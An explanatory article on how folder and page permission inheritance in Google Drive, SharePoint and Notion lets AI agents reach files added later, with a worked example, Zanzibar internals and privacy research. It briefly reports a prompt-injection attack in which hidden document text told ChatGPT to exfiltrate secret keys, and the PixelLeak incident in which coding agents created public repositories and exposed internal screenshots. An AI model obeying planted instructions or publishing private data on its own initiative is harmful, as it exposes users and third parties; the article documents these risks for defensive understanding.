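# Folder Permissions and Accidental Exposure When AI Agents Work in Shared Files

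## What it means to give an agent a folder

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, small functions for things like searching a mailbox, opening a document or saving a file. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a loop in which a user states a task in ordinary language and the model calls one tool after another until it has finished. The paper's example is a request to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a text file. An agent doing this kind of work needs access to the places where people keep their documents, and people often share a whole folder because choosing files one by one is tedious. But the folder's contents change after the agent gets access, and other people can read them.

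In this invented example, Ana owns a Google Drive folder called "Northwind project", which holds meeting notes, a schedule and a budget. She shares it with an AI agent as an editor so that it can write a weekly summary. Ben, a colleague, can also edit the folder. Some weeks later, he adds a spreadsheet of the team's salaries because he is working out staff costs and the budget is already there. The folder also has a subfolder, "For client", which Ana opened to anyone with the link so that Carol, the client, can read drafts without needing an account.

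| Item | What it holds | Sharing that someone set on it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| "Northwind project" (folder) | Notes, schedule, budget, weekly summaries | Ana owns it; Ben and the agent are editors |
| Salary spreadsheet (file in that folder) | The team's pay | Ben owns it; nobody set any sharing on it |
| "For client" (subfolder) | Drafts for Carol | Anyone with the link can view |

Everyone here acts normally, but Google passes a folder's permissions down to the files inside it, so the agent can open the salary spreadsheet even though neither Ana nor Ben decided that it should. The agent can also save files anywhere in the folder, including "For client", where Carol and anyone she forwards the link to can read them.

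So Ana would want to know what the agent can read and who can read what the agent writes. She could have answered both questions on the day she shared the folder, but her first answer would have gone out of date when Ben saved his spreadsheet. To answer the first, she has to check which items the agent can open, while the second requires working out a location's audience, meaning everyone who can open it.

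### Principals, lists and roles

Most of the vocabulary is fifty years old. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and therefore as "the unit of accountability". Ana and Ben are principals, and a group, an app or an agent can be one too. An access control list is attached to a file or folder and records which principals may use it.

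Google Drive keeps a list of this kind for every file and folder. Google describes each entry as a type paired with a role. The type is a user, a group, a domain (everyone in an organisation) or anyone. A role is a named collection of permissions, according to Google's *Roles and permissions*. A viewer can open a file, a commenter can also leave comments on it, and an editor can change it. The sharing menu's "viewer" and "editor" are named "reader" and "writer" in Google's programming interface.

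Ana only wanted one new document a week, but adding files to a folder in her own Drive requires the editor role, which also lets a principal read and change what is already there. The "anyone" entry on "For client" names nobody, so there is no one to hold to account. Ana can see from the list that the link is on, but not that Carol has it, or who else does.

The agent reaches all this through a connector, the software link between an agent and a file service. Anthropic's *Google Drive*, the directory page for the connector that its model Claude uses, lists eleven tools, including search_files, read_file_content, create_file, update_file and share_file. The model chooses a tool, and the connector sends the request to Google along with a credential. Google's servers then check whether that credential has the necessary rights, regardless of the model's judgement. Because the tools include share_file,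 an agent with a high enough role can also change who has access to a file.

Ana adds the agent to the folder as she would add a new colleague, and a similar arrangement exists in practice. For Claude Tag, a version of Claude that teams use in shared chat channels, Anthropic recommends a dedicated Google account, which has no access to anything until someone shares particular folders with it. Many other connectors have no account of their own and use the access of whoever signed in. What an agent can read depends heavily on whose permissions apply, but the lists and roles are the same either way.

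### Files, folders, page trees, workspaces and shared drives

If Ana shares a file, the grant covers only that file, but if she shares a folder, it covers the folder, its subfolders and their contents. Google's *REST Resource* reference calls this a "folder hierarchy".

Folders on a person's own computer raise the same issue. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) announces a desktop tool for everyday office work. The user picks a folder, and Claude can then read, edit or create files in it. Anthropic says Claude can't read or edit anything the user hasn't explicitly given it access to. This restricts Claude to the chosen folders but doesn't control which files end up in them. One of Anthropic's examples is tidying a downloads folder, where new files arrive often.

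In Notion, an online service for notes and databases, a page can act as both a file and a folder because it can contain other pages. When someone shares a page with a connection, Notion's word for a connector, the connection also gets access to all the pages nested under that page. This is easy to miss because a page looks like a document. Access includes nested pages added later, so someone who shares a one-page brief in March may be sharing thirty pages by June.

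Those trees sit inside a workspace, which a whole team or company shares and which includes its members and all their pages. Adding a connection to a Notion workspace doesn't by itself give the connection access to all those pages. An internal connection, which a team builds for its own use, starts with no page access, and its requests return errors until someone shares a page with it.

A shared drive is Google's container for a team's files. Ana personally owns "Northwind project", but files in a shared drive belong to the drive, as Google's *Shared drive versus My Drive API differences* explains. According to Google's *Manage folders with limited and expansive access*, every member sees the same list of items in a given folder, apart from folders that someone has restricted. If Ana's company kept all its projects in one shared drive and made the agent a member, Northwind would be a small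 part of what the agent could read.

### Two approvals

Besides sharing the folder, somebody usually has to approve the app behind the agent. Most services handle this approval through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give an app access to an account without giving it the password. The approval names one or more scopes, each covering a category of data and actions. The Drive scopes in Google's *Class DriveService.Scope* reference include one to "See, edit, create, and delete all of your Google Drive files" and a much narrower one for only the files the person uses with that app.

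An app needs both a scope that allows the kind of action it is trying to take and permission on the items involved. If the agent has editor access to Ana's folder but only a scope for reading, it can read the meeting notes but can't save a summary. If it has the widest scope but nobody has shared "Northwind project" with it, it finds nothing from the project. With both approvals in place, it can write the summary, and it can also open the salary spreadsheet.

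Microsoft's documentation for SharePoint, its service for sites and shared files, gives the most explicit account of the rule in describing a family of scopes with "Selected" in their names. After an administrator consents to one of these scopes for an app, the app still has access to nothing until someone gives it a role on a particular site, list, folder or file. Microsoft says that an app with a role on a list is also denied access if its token (the digital pass it presents with each request) lacks the scope. When an app acts for a signed-in person, SharePoint allows only what both the app's rights and the person's rights permit.

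Notion's *Overview* of its connections makes a similar distinction between "capabilities", which are what a connection can do, and "content access", which is the pages it can do it to. Reading, updating and inserting are separate capabilities, so a connection that can only read can't change a database, even if Notion users have shared it with that connection. The same distinction can cause a puzzling error in ChatGPT. OpenAI warns that users whose organisation hasn't approved the scope for editing may be able to view a Drive file but get a permission error when they try to update it.

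Microsoft's Files.Read.All permission comes in two forms, and the second is an important exception. The first lets an app acting for a signed-in user read only the files that user can open. The second lets an app running with no user present read every file in the organisation, even if nobody has shared anything with it. Microsoft notes that only an administrator can consent to the second form, which is some protection, but after that the access lists on individual folders don't restrict the app.

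Microsoft also calls scopes "delegated permissions", so two people can both truthfully say that the app "has permission" when one means its scopes and the other means the permissions on the folder itself.

It also matters who gives each approval, and when. Ana, or an administrator on her behalf, accepts the scope once, on a screen that lists categories of data. GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* explains that scopes limit what an app can do with a user's access and never add to it. But the files a user can access keep changing. Ben's spreadsheet became readable to the agent when he saved it in the folder, and no consent screen appeared because the scope had not changed. Ana had approved a folder, and she or an administrator had approved a scope, but nobody had specifically approved the agent's access to the salaries.

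### Accidents and break-ins

In the Northwind case, Google's servers find the agent on the folder's access list and correctly return the spreadsheet. If the agent then writes a summary that mentions a salary and saves it in "For client", Carol can read it through the link Ana made for her. This is accidental exposure, in which information reaches people who were never meant to have it even though every component works as designed.

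OpenAI says ChatGPT can reach only the content available to the account a person connects, and Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* tells users that Claude "mirrors your existing permissions". There's no particular reason to doubt either claim. But these assurances address the risk that an agent might exceed its permissions, and Ana's problem is that the permissions themselves are wider than she intends or remembers. This is usually called oversharing, and it was common long before people used agents.

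Much of the research on agent security is about deliberate attacks, including all eleven case studies that Christodorescu and colleagues analyse. Typically the attacker uses prompt injection, planting instructions in content that the agent will read. TechSpot's *ChatGPT vulnerability allows hidden prompts to steal Google Drive cloud data* describes one such attack, since mitigated, in which a shared document contained invisible text telling ChatGPT to search the victim's Drive for secret keys and send them out. Even there the agent used access that it really had, and it was an attack because someone planted the hidden text. Giving an agent access to more files increases both what an attacker can steal and what the agent can expose by accident.

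PixelLeak, a report by the security firm Glow, describes coding agents that accidentally exposed more than 13,000 internal screenshots to the public. Developers had asked the agents to show that visual changes to software worked, and reviewers needed before-and-after pictures. On GitHub, where programmers store and review code, a person can attach a picture through the website, but the command-line tools that agents use could not do this for private projects. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations*, the agents instead put the pictures in public repositories and linked to them from the private ones. One agent's recorded reasoning shows that it concluded privately stored pictures would appear broken to the reviewers, so it created a new public repository.

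In PixelLeak, the agents chose or created the public place themselves, while in Northwind, Ana's agent would only have to use a folder she had already opened to others. Nobody gets past a check in either case. TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* puts the PixelLeak count at 343 organisations and more than 900 repositories.

Accidents are also hard to notice because there is no intruder. One of the organisations was a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, where an agent had been checking a fix to an internal billing screen. As proof, the agent uploaded pictures that included a utility company's billing records to a public repository in the developer's personal account. The security team received no alert because the agent was running on an employee's laptop and the pictures were outside the company's GitHub organisation. The records were still public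 when Glow contacted the company.

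## How folder access reaches files added later

When Ben saved the salary spreadsheet in "Northwind project", nobody changed a sharing setting, but the agent could still open the file. Ana had shared the folder with the agent, which added one entry to the folder's permissions. Google checks what that entry allows when somebody tries to open a file, so it also covers files added after Ana shared the folder.

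The rule behind this, permission inheritance, fits on one line:

$$\text{access}(\text{item}) = \text{direct}(\text{item}) \cup \text{access}(\text{parent})$$

Here direct(item) is the set of principals named on the item itself, the parent is the folder that contains it, and ∪ means "everyone in either set". A folder is also an item, so the same formula gives its access, and the calculation repeats for each parent folder until it reaches one with no parent. The exception is cut inheritance, a setting that stops the calculation at a chosen item, so that access(item) is just direct(item). Services differ in how they offer this setting and who may use it.

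Ben's spreadsheet is shared directly only with Ben, but Ana and the agent also have access because they can read the parent folder. The "For client" subfolder is shared directly with anyone who has the link, and Ana, Ben and the agent inherit access from the folder above. Because a subfolder inherits everyone who can read its parent, it never has fewer readers than the parent unless someone turns off inheritance. If Ben made a subfolder called "Private" inside Northwind and changed nothing else, the agent could read everything in it.

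The formula also has no date in it, so it applies equally to a file that Ben adds next year and one that was there when Ana shared the folder.

### Tracing one check

*Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the system Google uses to store and check permissions for Drive, Calendar, YouTube and other services. At the time, it held more than two trillion permission records and handled over 10 million requests a second. OpenFGA's *What is Google Zanzibar?* describes an open-source project that follows the same design, so the approach is no longer unique to Google.

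Each Zanzibar record links an object to a user through a relation such as "owner" or "viewer". With the notation slightly simplified, the Northwind records would look like this:

| Record | Meaning |
| :- | :- |
| `doc:salaries#owner@ben` | Ben owns the spreadsheet |
| `doc:salaries#parent@folder:northwind` | The spreadsheet is in the Northwind folder |
| `folder:northwind#owner@ana` | Ana owns the folder |
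| `folder:northwind#editor@ben` | Ben can edit the folder |
| `folder:northwind#editor@agent` | The agent can edit the folder |

A service also writes general rules that apply to all its documents. In the paper's example, every owner counts as an editor and every editor counts as a viewer. Another rule tells the servers to "look up the parent folder of the document and inherit its viewers". Suppose owners and editors of folders count as viewers in the same way, and the agent now asks to open the spreadsheet:

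1. The servers look for a record naming the agent as a viewer of the spreadsheet. There isn't one.
2. Editors and owners count as viewers, so the servers look for the agent among those as well. The only such record names Ben.
3. The parent rule leads to the Northwind folder, and the question becomes whether the agent is a viewer of that folder.
4. No record names the agent as a viewer of the folder, but one names it as an editor. That is enough, and the file opens.

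In practice the servers try these routes at the same time and abandon the rest once one determines the answer. The paper's example is also simpler than Drive because it passes down only the right to view. Drive passes down the folder's roles, so Ana's agent can change Ben's figures as well as read them. Google's services typically need about 500 lines of such rules, and Drive's are presumably more complicated than this.

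None of the spreadsheet's stored records mentions the agent. Zanzibar's Read command returns an item's stored records, which for the spreadsheet would list Ben and the parent folder. Its Expand command follows the rules and returns everyone with access, including the agent. Finding out who can open a file takes the kind of list Expand returns.

The agent can also find the spreadsheet through a search, without being pointed to it. Pang and colleagues report that Drive often makes tens to hundreds of these permission checks to produce a single set of search results. When Ana's agent searches for "staff costs" while writing its weekly summary, Ben's file passes the check like any other file in the folder and can appear in the results.

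### Copied permissions and moved files

Some systems copy permissions once instead of looking them up each time. On Linux, a directory (folder) can have a default access list. Arch Linux's *acl* (2002), a manual page, explains that this default sets only the "initial" list of each object created in the directory. A new file gets its own copy, adjusted for the permissions the creating program requests, and later changes to the default don't affect that copy.

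It's tempting to think that copying would have protected Ben. It wouldn't. If the agent is on the directory's default list when Ben saves his spreadsheet, the copy includes the agent. The two designs come apart when people change their minds or move things:

| Event | Rule checked at each request | List copied at creation |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Ben saves a new file after the agent joins the folder's list | The agent can open it | The agent can open it |
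| Ana adds the agent to a folder that already has files | The agent can open all of them | The agent can open only files created from then on |
| Ana takes the agent off the folder's list | The agent loses every file it reached through the folder | The agent keeps the files that copied its entry |
| Ben moves an old file into the folder | The agent can open it | The file keeps its old list |
| Ben moves a file out of the folder | The agent loses it, unless someone shared the file itself | The file keeps its old list |

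The entries about moving follow from which system calls trigger the copying on Linux. The calls Arch Linux lists can all create something new, and the list doesn't include renaming or moving a file.

When the system checks permissions at each request, Ana can end the agent's access by deleting one entry. But moving a folder can expose old material. In a Zanzibar-style system, moving a subfolder means changing only the record that names its parent, however many files are underneath. If Ben drags in a subfolder of 50 old files that he wrote for himself, long before anyone at the company used an agent, the agent could read all 50 at the next check. Moving them out again ends the access, but if the agent has already put a salary in a weekly summary, it stays there.

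### How fast the first decision goes out of date

Suppose Northwind held 40 files when Ana approved the agent, and the team adds 25 a month. After a year there are 40 + 25 × 12 = 340 files. Nobody considered 300 of them (88%) when Ana approved the agent, because those files didn't exist yet or were somewhere else.

| Months since the grant | Files in the folder | Added since the grant | Share added since |
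| -: | -: | -: | -: |
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 65 | 25 | 38% |
| 2 | 90 | 50 | 56% |
| 6 | 190 | 150 | 79% |
| 12 | 340 | 300 | 88% |

The later files outnumber the original ones once the team has added 40, which takes about seven weeks. These figures are invented, and the share of later files would grow more slowly in an older folder. If Northwind had started with 340 files and added files at the same rate, the later ones would make up 47% after a year. The share grows fastest in new project folders, and somebody is also likely to set up an agent when a project is new.

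The calculation weights every file equally, though one salary spreadsheet may matter more than 200 meeting schedules. It also counts only new files, so it misses content added to old ones. If Ben had typed the salaries into a new tab of the existing budget, the count wouldn't have changed. The figure of 40 may also overstate how many files Ana considered, since she may not have looked through the folder before sharing it.

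### The "new enemy" problem

The Zanzibar paper describes a related risk, the "new enemy" problem, in which the system applies an old access list to new content. In its first example, Alice removes Bob from a folder's access list, then asks Charlie to move new documents into the folder, where they inherit its list. Bob shouldn't be able to see them, but if a server checks his request against a copy of the list from before his removal, it lets him in. In the second example, Alice removes Bob from a single document and Charlie then adds new text to it, with the same risk.

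Google keeps its permission data in more than 30 places around the world, and most checks use a nearby copy that may be several seconds out of date. Checking the latest data every time would mean waiting for distant data centres.

In Google's solution, the database gives every change a timestamp, and if one change led to another, the earlier change gets the earlier timestamp. So Bob's removal has an earlier timestamp than the arrival of Charlie's documents. A check that uses data from before the documents arrived finds no link between them and the folder, so Bob can't reach them through it. A check that uses data from after they arrived also includes Bob's removal, so he still can't reach them through the folder.

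When someone saves a change to an existing document, the service gets a token containing the current timestamp from Zanzibar and stores the token with the new version. The service sends this token with later permission checks, and Zanzibar must then use permission data at least as recent as the timestamp.

If Ana removes the agent and then tells Ben the folder is safe for salaries, this guarantee means he can rely on what she said. It doesn't protect him if she never removes the agent, because even a fully up-to-date access list still includes the agent, and the servers correctly let it open the file. Google has dealt with permission data that is a few seconds out of date, but that doesn't help with a decision to share the folder that Ana may have made a year ago.

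### The person who adds the file

Ana chose to use an agent, but Ben didn't. The University of Michigan's *Google* help page explains that files in Drive inherit a folder's permissions but still belong to whoever created them. This is also true when someone moves their own file into a shared folder. So Ben owns the spreadsheet, but who can read it depends partly on Ana.

Researchers call this interdependent privacy, meaning that one person's privacy depends on what others decide to share. The best-known case is the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a company collected data on Facebook users who agreed to take a survey and on their friends, who hadn't agreed to anything.

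Well before AI agents could use cloud storage, *The Curious Case of the PDF Converter that Likes Mozart* (Harkous, Rahman and colleagues, 2016) examined 100 Google Drive apps, picked at random from those featured in Google's Chrome store. The researchers connected the apps to a test account and compared the permissions each one requested with what its functions needed. Of the 100 apps, 76 asked for access to every file in the user's Drive, and 64 asked for more access than they needed. A PDF converter, for example, needs only the file that the user picks.

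In the same team's experiments with 210 people, the most effective warnings showed users what an app could infer about them. Among these warnings, those about a user's relations with other people led users to install half as many needlessly intrusive apps as those about the user alone.

Harkous and Aberer (2017), in *If You Can't Beat them, Join them*, asked how much of a person's exposure comes from other people's apps. They had file metadata from 183 Drive users, who had installed 131 apps from 99 companies. For each user, they added up the fraction of that user's files that each company could open. The total is 1 if one company can open every file, or if two companies can each open half.

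Among users who shared at least 5% of their files, the median score was 1.00 from the user's own apps and 1.39 from collaborators' apps, or 39% higher. Among those who shared at least 60%, the difference was 523%.

Suppose Ben has 67 files, the median in that study, and keeps 12 of them in the Northwind folder. If an agent gets access to the folder, his score rises by 12/67, or about 0.18, even though he hasn't installed anything.

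The 39% figure needs some caution because Harkous and Aberer didn't know which apps the collaborators used, so they gave each one the apps of a randomly chosen user from the same data. The users also came from the researchers' own privacy-focused app store and were probably not typical. The model could make the figure too low in one respect, because it fixed everyone's files and collaborators at the start and so leaves out growth like Northwind's from 40 files to 340. The direction of the result seems solid for anyone who shares a lot of files with several people, but the exact size is less reliable.

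They also ran a role-playing experiment in which 141 people chose apps, some after seeing how much of their data a company already had. When a friend had already used one of two suitable apps, 88% of those who saw this information picked the friend's app, compared with 53% of those who didn't. At the end, about 90% of participants said they'd want to know when a friend installed an app that could reach their shared files, and 75% to 78% were happy for collaborators to get the same notice about them. At the time, storage providers gave people no control over whether their collaborators' apps could open files they owned.

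Later research has found the same pattern beyond storage. *Interdependent Privacy Issues Are Pervasive Among Third-Party Applications* (2021) found interdependent privacy risks on every platform it covered, including cloud tools. *IDPFilter* (2024) identified permissions on several app platforms that let a user hand over somebody else's data. *Beyond the Scope* (Wan, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes how add-ons for Google Workspace and Microsoft OneDrive can reach files that other people own if the person who installed the add-on is a collaborator on them.

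The agent itself may not reliably protect Ben. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 97 invented situations in which sharing something would expose a third person. Six recognised more than 90% of the time that the information belonged to several people. They did worse at working out who else it concerned, and five scored below 77% when asked whether sharing would be appropriate.

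The right answer to that last question was always no, so a model that objected to everything would have got full marks, which makes the results look worse. But the models were Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, which are now old, and stronger models may do better. The test also covered only the models' opinions about sharing, not how they carried out tasks. It would be unwise for Ben to rely on the agent noticing.

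### Does adding a file mean accepting its readers?

An obvious reply to Ben's complaint is that he knew other people used the folder, he could have saved the spreadsheet somewhere else, and by putting it there he accepted that anyone who reads the folder could read it.

This is mostly right for human readers. Ben works with Ana, can see her name on the folder, and knows she might open the file. If he didn't want her to, he made a mistake, and it's hard to fault the folder's permissions.

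How well the reply works for an agent depends on how the agent gets access. If it has its own account, its name is on the folder's list, and Ben could have seen it and asked about it if he didn't understand what it was. But many connectors use the access of the person who signed in. After Ana connects an agent through her account, the list still shows only Ana and Ben, so Ben had no way of discovering the new reader and can hardly have accepted it.

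A defender of the reply might say that Ana could always have pasted the spreadsheet into a chatbot, and that trusting her includes trusting her not to. People made a similar point in August 2026, when OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search a user's Apple Messages. *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) notes that anyone could already screenshot a text or copy it into ChatGPT, but that the plugin makes searching across conversations much easier. OpenAI says the plugin runs locally by default and reads messages only when the user asks for something from them, but the other people in those conversations still aren't notified.

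When Ana pastes in a spreadsheet, she has found it, probably read some of it, and decided to hand it over. A connector also covers files she has never opened, including ones she doesn't know are there. Ben's trust in her judgement doesn't help him with files she never decided to share.

Problems also arise when a reader is added after a file is saved. Ben might have saved his spreadsheet in March, when only he and Ana could read it, and Ana might have added the agent to the folder in June. Inheritance would then let the agent read the spreadsheet. If saving a file means accepting the folder's readers, it must also mean accepting any reader added later. Saving the spreadsheet is weak evidence that Ben agreed to that.

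In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report that existing models treat consent as one person agreeing once to one service for one purpose. They argue that consent isn't always individual, and they leave open whose consent should count when an agent affects people who have never dealt with it. They also warn against asking for approval at every step, because cookie banners have already taught people to click without reading.

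Ben's consent may not be the right test in a workplace, because the company might be entitled to let an agent read its project files whether or not he agrees. He still needs to know about the agent so that he can put the salaries somewhere else. Harkous and Aberer point out that administrators are supposed to be able to see the apps that team members install, but Ben isn't an administrator.

The reply doesn't work at all for the people whose pay is in the spreadsheet. They didn't add the file or share the folder, and they may not know that either exists. Even one person's records can involve many other people. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an AI impersonator based on an archive of conversations with 2,949 other people who hadn't explicitly consented. The researchers removed third parties' names, and note that this can make such a system worse at recalling useful information.

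## How Google Drive, SharePoint and Notion differ

Suppose Ben learns about the agent and wants to block it from the salary spreadsheet while keeping the file next to the related budget. Google Drive, SharePoint and Notion all pass access down from a folder or page to its contents, so he needs an exception, and each service has its own rules for making one. They also differ in whether Ben could have discovered the agent by looking at the folder.

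### Google Drive

For years, Drive let people make an exception for a single file. If Ana had shared a folder with ten colleagues, she could remove one of them from one document, or lower that person's role on it by choosing "Update item only" in the sharing menu. As a result, two people could open the same folder and see different files. Google says this made it hard to know who had access to what.

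Google (2025) announced in February that it would end these exceptions. Under the new model, which Google calls expansive access, anyone with a role on a folder has at least that role on everything inside it. Shared drives already worked this way. To restrict access to part of a folder, people now have to set a subfolder to "limited access", Google's name for cut inheritance. Only the subfolder's owner and people added to it directly can then open it.

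Google made the change in stages. It removed "Update item only" on 22 September 2025, according to its *Upcoming Change to Drive Sharing Permissions* (2025). Apps could still make per-file exceptions through Google's programming interface, where Google planned to enforce the new rule from February 2026. The enforcement date ended up varying. CloudM, which sells software for moving a company's files into Drive, told customers that Google would start in mid-February but had given CloudM until mid-March. AODocs' *Required Google Update* gives 15 May 2026 as the date for customers of another product built on Drive. In April 2026, Google began converting the old exceptions to limited access, and its *Migration update on restricted access items* (2026) told users that the conversion wouldn't change who could open anything.

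Another change from September 2025 matters more for Ben. A file's owner can stop editors from sharing the file by turning off a setting called "Editors can change permissions and share". Before the change, if the owner put such a file in a shared folder, later changes to the folder's access applied to the file only if the file's owner had made them. So if Ben had turned the setting off for his spreadsheet and Ana had added the agent to the folder a month later, the agent couldn't have opened the spreadsheet, but now it could. Google said that, starting on 8 October 2025, it would put limited access on files that already had the setting off. Files whose owners turn it off after that date don't get this protection.

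#### Can a single file still have limited access?

Google's Help Center explains that Drive users can turn on limited access only for folders, but that Drive has applied it to some individual files during system-wide updates. This is why Google's developer guide describes the setting as unavailable for files, while its April 2026 notice tells users how to search for files that have it. The owner of such a file can turn limited access off but can't turn it back on.

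The migration has since finished, according to the University of Michigan's *Migration update for legacy restricted access files in Google Drive*. Some old files still have their own exceptions, which last until somebody switches them off, and every other file takes its folder's permissions. Searching for `owner:me is:limitedaccess` finds only the limited-access items that the searcher owns.

To keep his spreadsheet in Northwind but away from the agent, Ben has to create a subfolder, turn on "Limit access" for it, add Ana back and move the spreadsheet in. He should save any new file there only after limiting the subfolder, because until then the agent can open anything in it.

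In Ana's own Drive, Ben can limit the subfolder without asking anyone, because he owns the folders he creates and an owner can always limit a folder. Editors can change the setting too if the owner lets them change permissions, so an editor Ben adds to the subfolder might be able to turn inheritance back on. In a shared drive, only managers can turn limited access on or off, so Ben would probably have to ask one.

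Ana might also want the agent to edit the folder, because it writes the weekly summary, but only to view the budget. Google says that requests to reduce a role below the inherited one fail, so she can no longer lower the agent's role on that one file. She would have to put the budget in a limited-access folder and add the agent there as a viewer. If she later removed the agent from Northwind, it would still have access to the budget, because changes to the parent folder don't affect a limited-access folder.

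Sharing a folder with a group can also undo an exception. When Ben limits a folder, Drive may show him an "Access removed" list of those who can open the parent folder but not this one. Google warns that people on that list can still open the limited folder if they belong to a group with access, or if its general access setting allows it. If the agent's account belonged to a "Northwind team" group and Ben shared the folder with that group, the agent would regain access.

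#### What the agent still sees

People who can open Northwind but not the limited subfolder still see the subfolder's name, greyed out. They cannot see even the names of items that Google limited automatically.

So Ben should choose the subfolder's name carefully. CloudM advises companies to look for revealing names, such as a folder called "Redundancy-Plans-2026", before they move files into Drive. An agent could list the contents of Northwind, notice a folder with a name like that and mention it in the weekly summary without opening anything.

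If the agent requests the contents of a limited folder through the programming interface, Google returns an empty list, just as it would for an empty folder. A connector has to check the `canListChildren` field to tell the difference. The permission record of someone who can see only the folder's name also lists their role as "reader". The values `inheritedPermissionsDisabled=true` and `view=metadata`, elsewhere in the record, show that they can't open the folder. If Ana's administrator wrote a script that collected only names and roles, it would wrongly report that the agent could read Ben's subfolder.

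#### Was it a good change?

The argument for expansive access is that it makes permissions predictable. CloudM reports that Google's user research found people were confused when some team members could see an item and others couldn't, with no explanation. Predictability also helps anyone working out what an agent can reach. Under the old rules, Ana would have had to check for exceptions file by file. Now the folder's access list shows the minimum access people have to everything inside it, apart from limited folders and files with leftover exceptions.

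Google Drive's restriction on removing inherited permissions hurts people who depended on withholding single files in a shared folder. Curtin (2026) told other Drive administrators in *Drive Inheritance* that one school system kept students' support and health plans in a folder that all staff could view. A script removed the inherited permissions from each file so that only the right staff could see each student's plan. This worked for about six years, until the script began to fail in March 2026 with an error message that said to use limited access. Any plan added after that would presumably have stayed open to all staff until the school found another method.

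Companies that build on Drive have had to find workarounds. CloudM now puts each restricted file in its own folder, so "Confidential-Budget.xlsx" goes in a folder called "_Confidential-Budget.xlsx". AODocs can no longer set a document's permissions by its type or approval stage if the file is in a folder that users can see in Drive.

The old option would have let Ben fix his mistake faster, but it wouldn't have prevented it, because he never thought about sharing. The timing is also unfortunate, since Google began previewing its own connector for AI agents in April 2026, the same month it started converting the old exceptions.

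Ben has to know that the agent has access before he can make an exception. Drive's sharing list can show him the agent only if the agent has its own account. Even then, he may not recognise it as an AI agent, and if it belongs to a group, he may see only the group's name.

### SharePoint

A SharePoint site contains libraries, which contain folders and files, and each of these inherits permissions from the level above unless somebody changes them. So if an administrator gives an agent access to a whole site, the agent can normally open everything in the site's libraries. Unlike Drive, SharePoint allows an exception at any level, including a single file.

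A SharePoint item can stop inheriting its parent's permissions, which Microsoft calls breaking inheritance. SharePoint copies the parent's permissions to the item, and people can then edit the copy. An owner or administrator can do this deliberately, though the button is not easy to find. UConn's *SharePoint Folder Permission Inheritance* describes opening "Manage access", then a small ellipsis, then "Advanced settings" to reach "Stop Inheriting Permissions".

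People also break inheritance without meaning to. Microsoft says this happens automatically whenever someone shares an individual document. It also warns that inheritance breaks when an administrator grants an app, including an agent with its own access as an app, permission to a library, folder or file. Granting access to a whole site collection doesn't break inheritance, because a site collection is the top level and has nothing to inherit from.

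#### What happens after the break

Suppose an administrator grants the agent access to Northwind, a folder in the company's "Projects" library. Northwind used to have the same permissions as the library, but now it has its own list. If an owner then adds a new colleague, Dana, on the library's permissions page, she won't be able to open Northwind. Neither Dana nor Ana is likely to guess that this is connected to an AI agent.

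Removals work differently. Microsoft says that when an owner removes a person from a library, SharePoint also removes that person from everything inside it, including items with broken inheritance, and nobody can restore those entries afterwards. *SPO*, a forum post, reports the same behavior with folders. The poster turned off inheritance on a folder and its subfolder, gave one user access to each separately, then removed the user from the outer folder. The user lost access to the subfolder as well.

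This also applies to apps. If an administrator removes the agent from a library, it loses access to every item in it, including items granted individually. That makes ending the agent's access simpler than in Drive, where a grant on a limited-access folder survives. But an administrator who only meant to narrow the agent's access would have to grant it access to Northwind again.

In SharePoint, some permissions added to a parent folder still reach subfolders that no longer inherit from it. According to Microsoft's *Sharing SharePoint folder items with unique permissions*, the ordinary Share button extends a folder's sharing to everything inside, including items that no longer inherit. Microsoft adds that users can't turn this off in the modern version of SharePoint.

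Kanchana112 (2025), in *Issue with Sub Folder Permission Inheritance Not Breaking Properly*, describes a problem with a subfolder, "Home", inside a folder, "Common". The team had stopped inheritance on "Home" and checked several times that it was off, but people they added to "Common" kept appearing on "Home". The accepted reply was to grant access through the advanced settings and untick a box that extends the grant to items with their own permissions.

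Scrivner (2026) describes a more serious case in *External Guest Access to SharePoint Online sub folder with restricted permissions*. Someone had shared a folder with a guest from outside the organisation, who could open two of its subfolders even though they were restricted to groups that didn't include the guest. A Microsoft staff moderator called this expected behaviour and compared a sharing link on the parent folder to a master key. The moderator advised unsharing the parent and sharing the six permitted subfolders individually. An automated answer in the same thread had suggested restricting the subfolders and then sharing the parent again, which by the moderator's account could have restored the guest's access to them.

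If Ben stops inheritance on his spreadsheet and removes the agent, the agent loses access at first. But if the agent has an ordinary user account and Ana later uses the Share button to give it the whole folder again, perhaps with a different role, it will probably regain access to the salaries. Ben can't rely on the exception lasting unless he knows how others will share the folder.

When an administrator grants an app access to a folder through the programming interface, it's less clear whether the app can reach subfolders that had already stopped inheriting permissions. Microsoft says only in general terms that its servers look for the app's entry on the item itself or on a parent. An administrator could check by having the app request a harmless test file in such a subfolder.

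#### Why people share the folder anyway

Giving an agent access to individual files would avoid much of this exposure, but SharePoint's limits discourage it. Each item with its own permissions counts as a separate "scope", and Microsoft allows up to 50,000 scopes in a library but recommends staying under 5,000. Sharing 10,000 files one at a time would add 10,000 scopes, double the recommended maximum, while putting them in one folder and sharing the folder would add one. Moving individually shared files into one folder afterward doesn't reduce the count, because SharePoint keeps their separate permissions.

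SharePoint also doesn't let anyone break inheritance on a folder that holds more than 100,000 items, although they can still do so for individual files inside it. Microsoft therefore suggests sharing a folder before it grows, ideally while it's empty. That's sensible for performance, but if an agent is given access to an empty folder, whoever approves that access hasn't seen any of the files the agent will read.

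Most contributors would have trouble finding out about an app's access. Vasil Michev, an independent Microsoft 365 specialist, tested these grants in *Granular permissions for working with files, list items and lists* on michev.info and found that an app with access to a folder gets all the files in it. He told a reader that the site's owners are not notified or asked to approve the grant, and that the app can use it as soon as the request succeeds. Michev confirmed that the permission entry existed by querying the programming interface, which Ben is unlikely to do. If the app has permission to read every file in the organisation, there may be no entry on Northwind to find.

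### Notion

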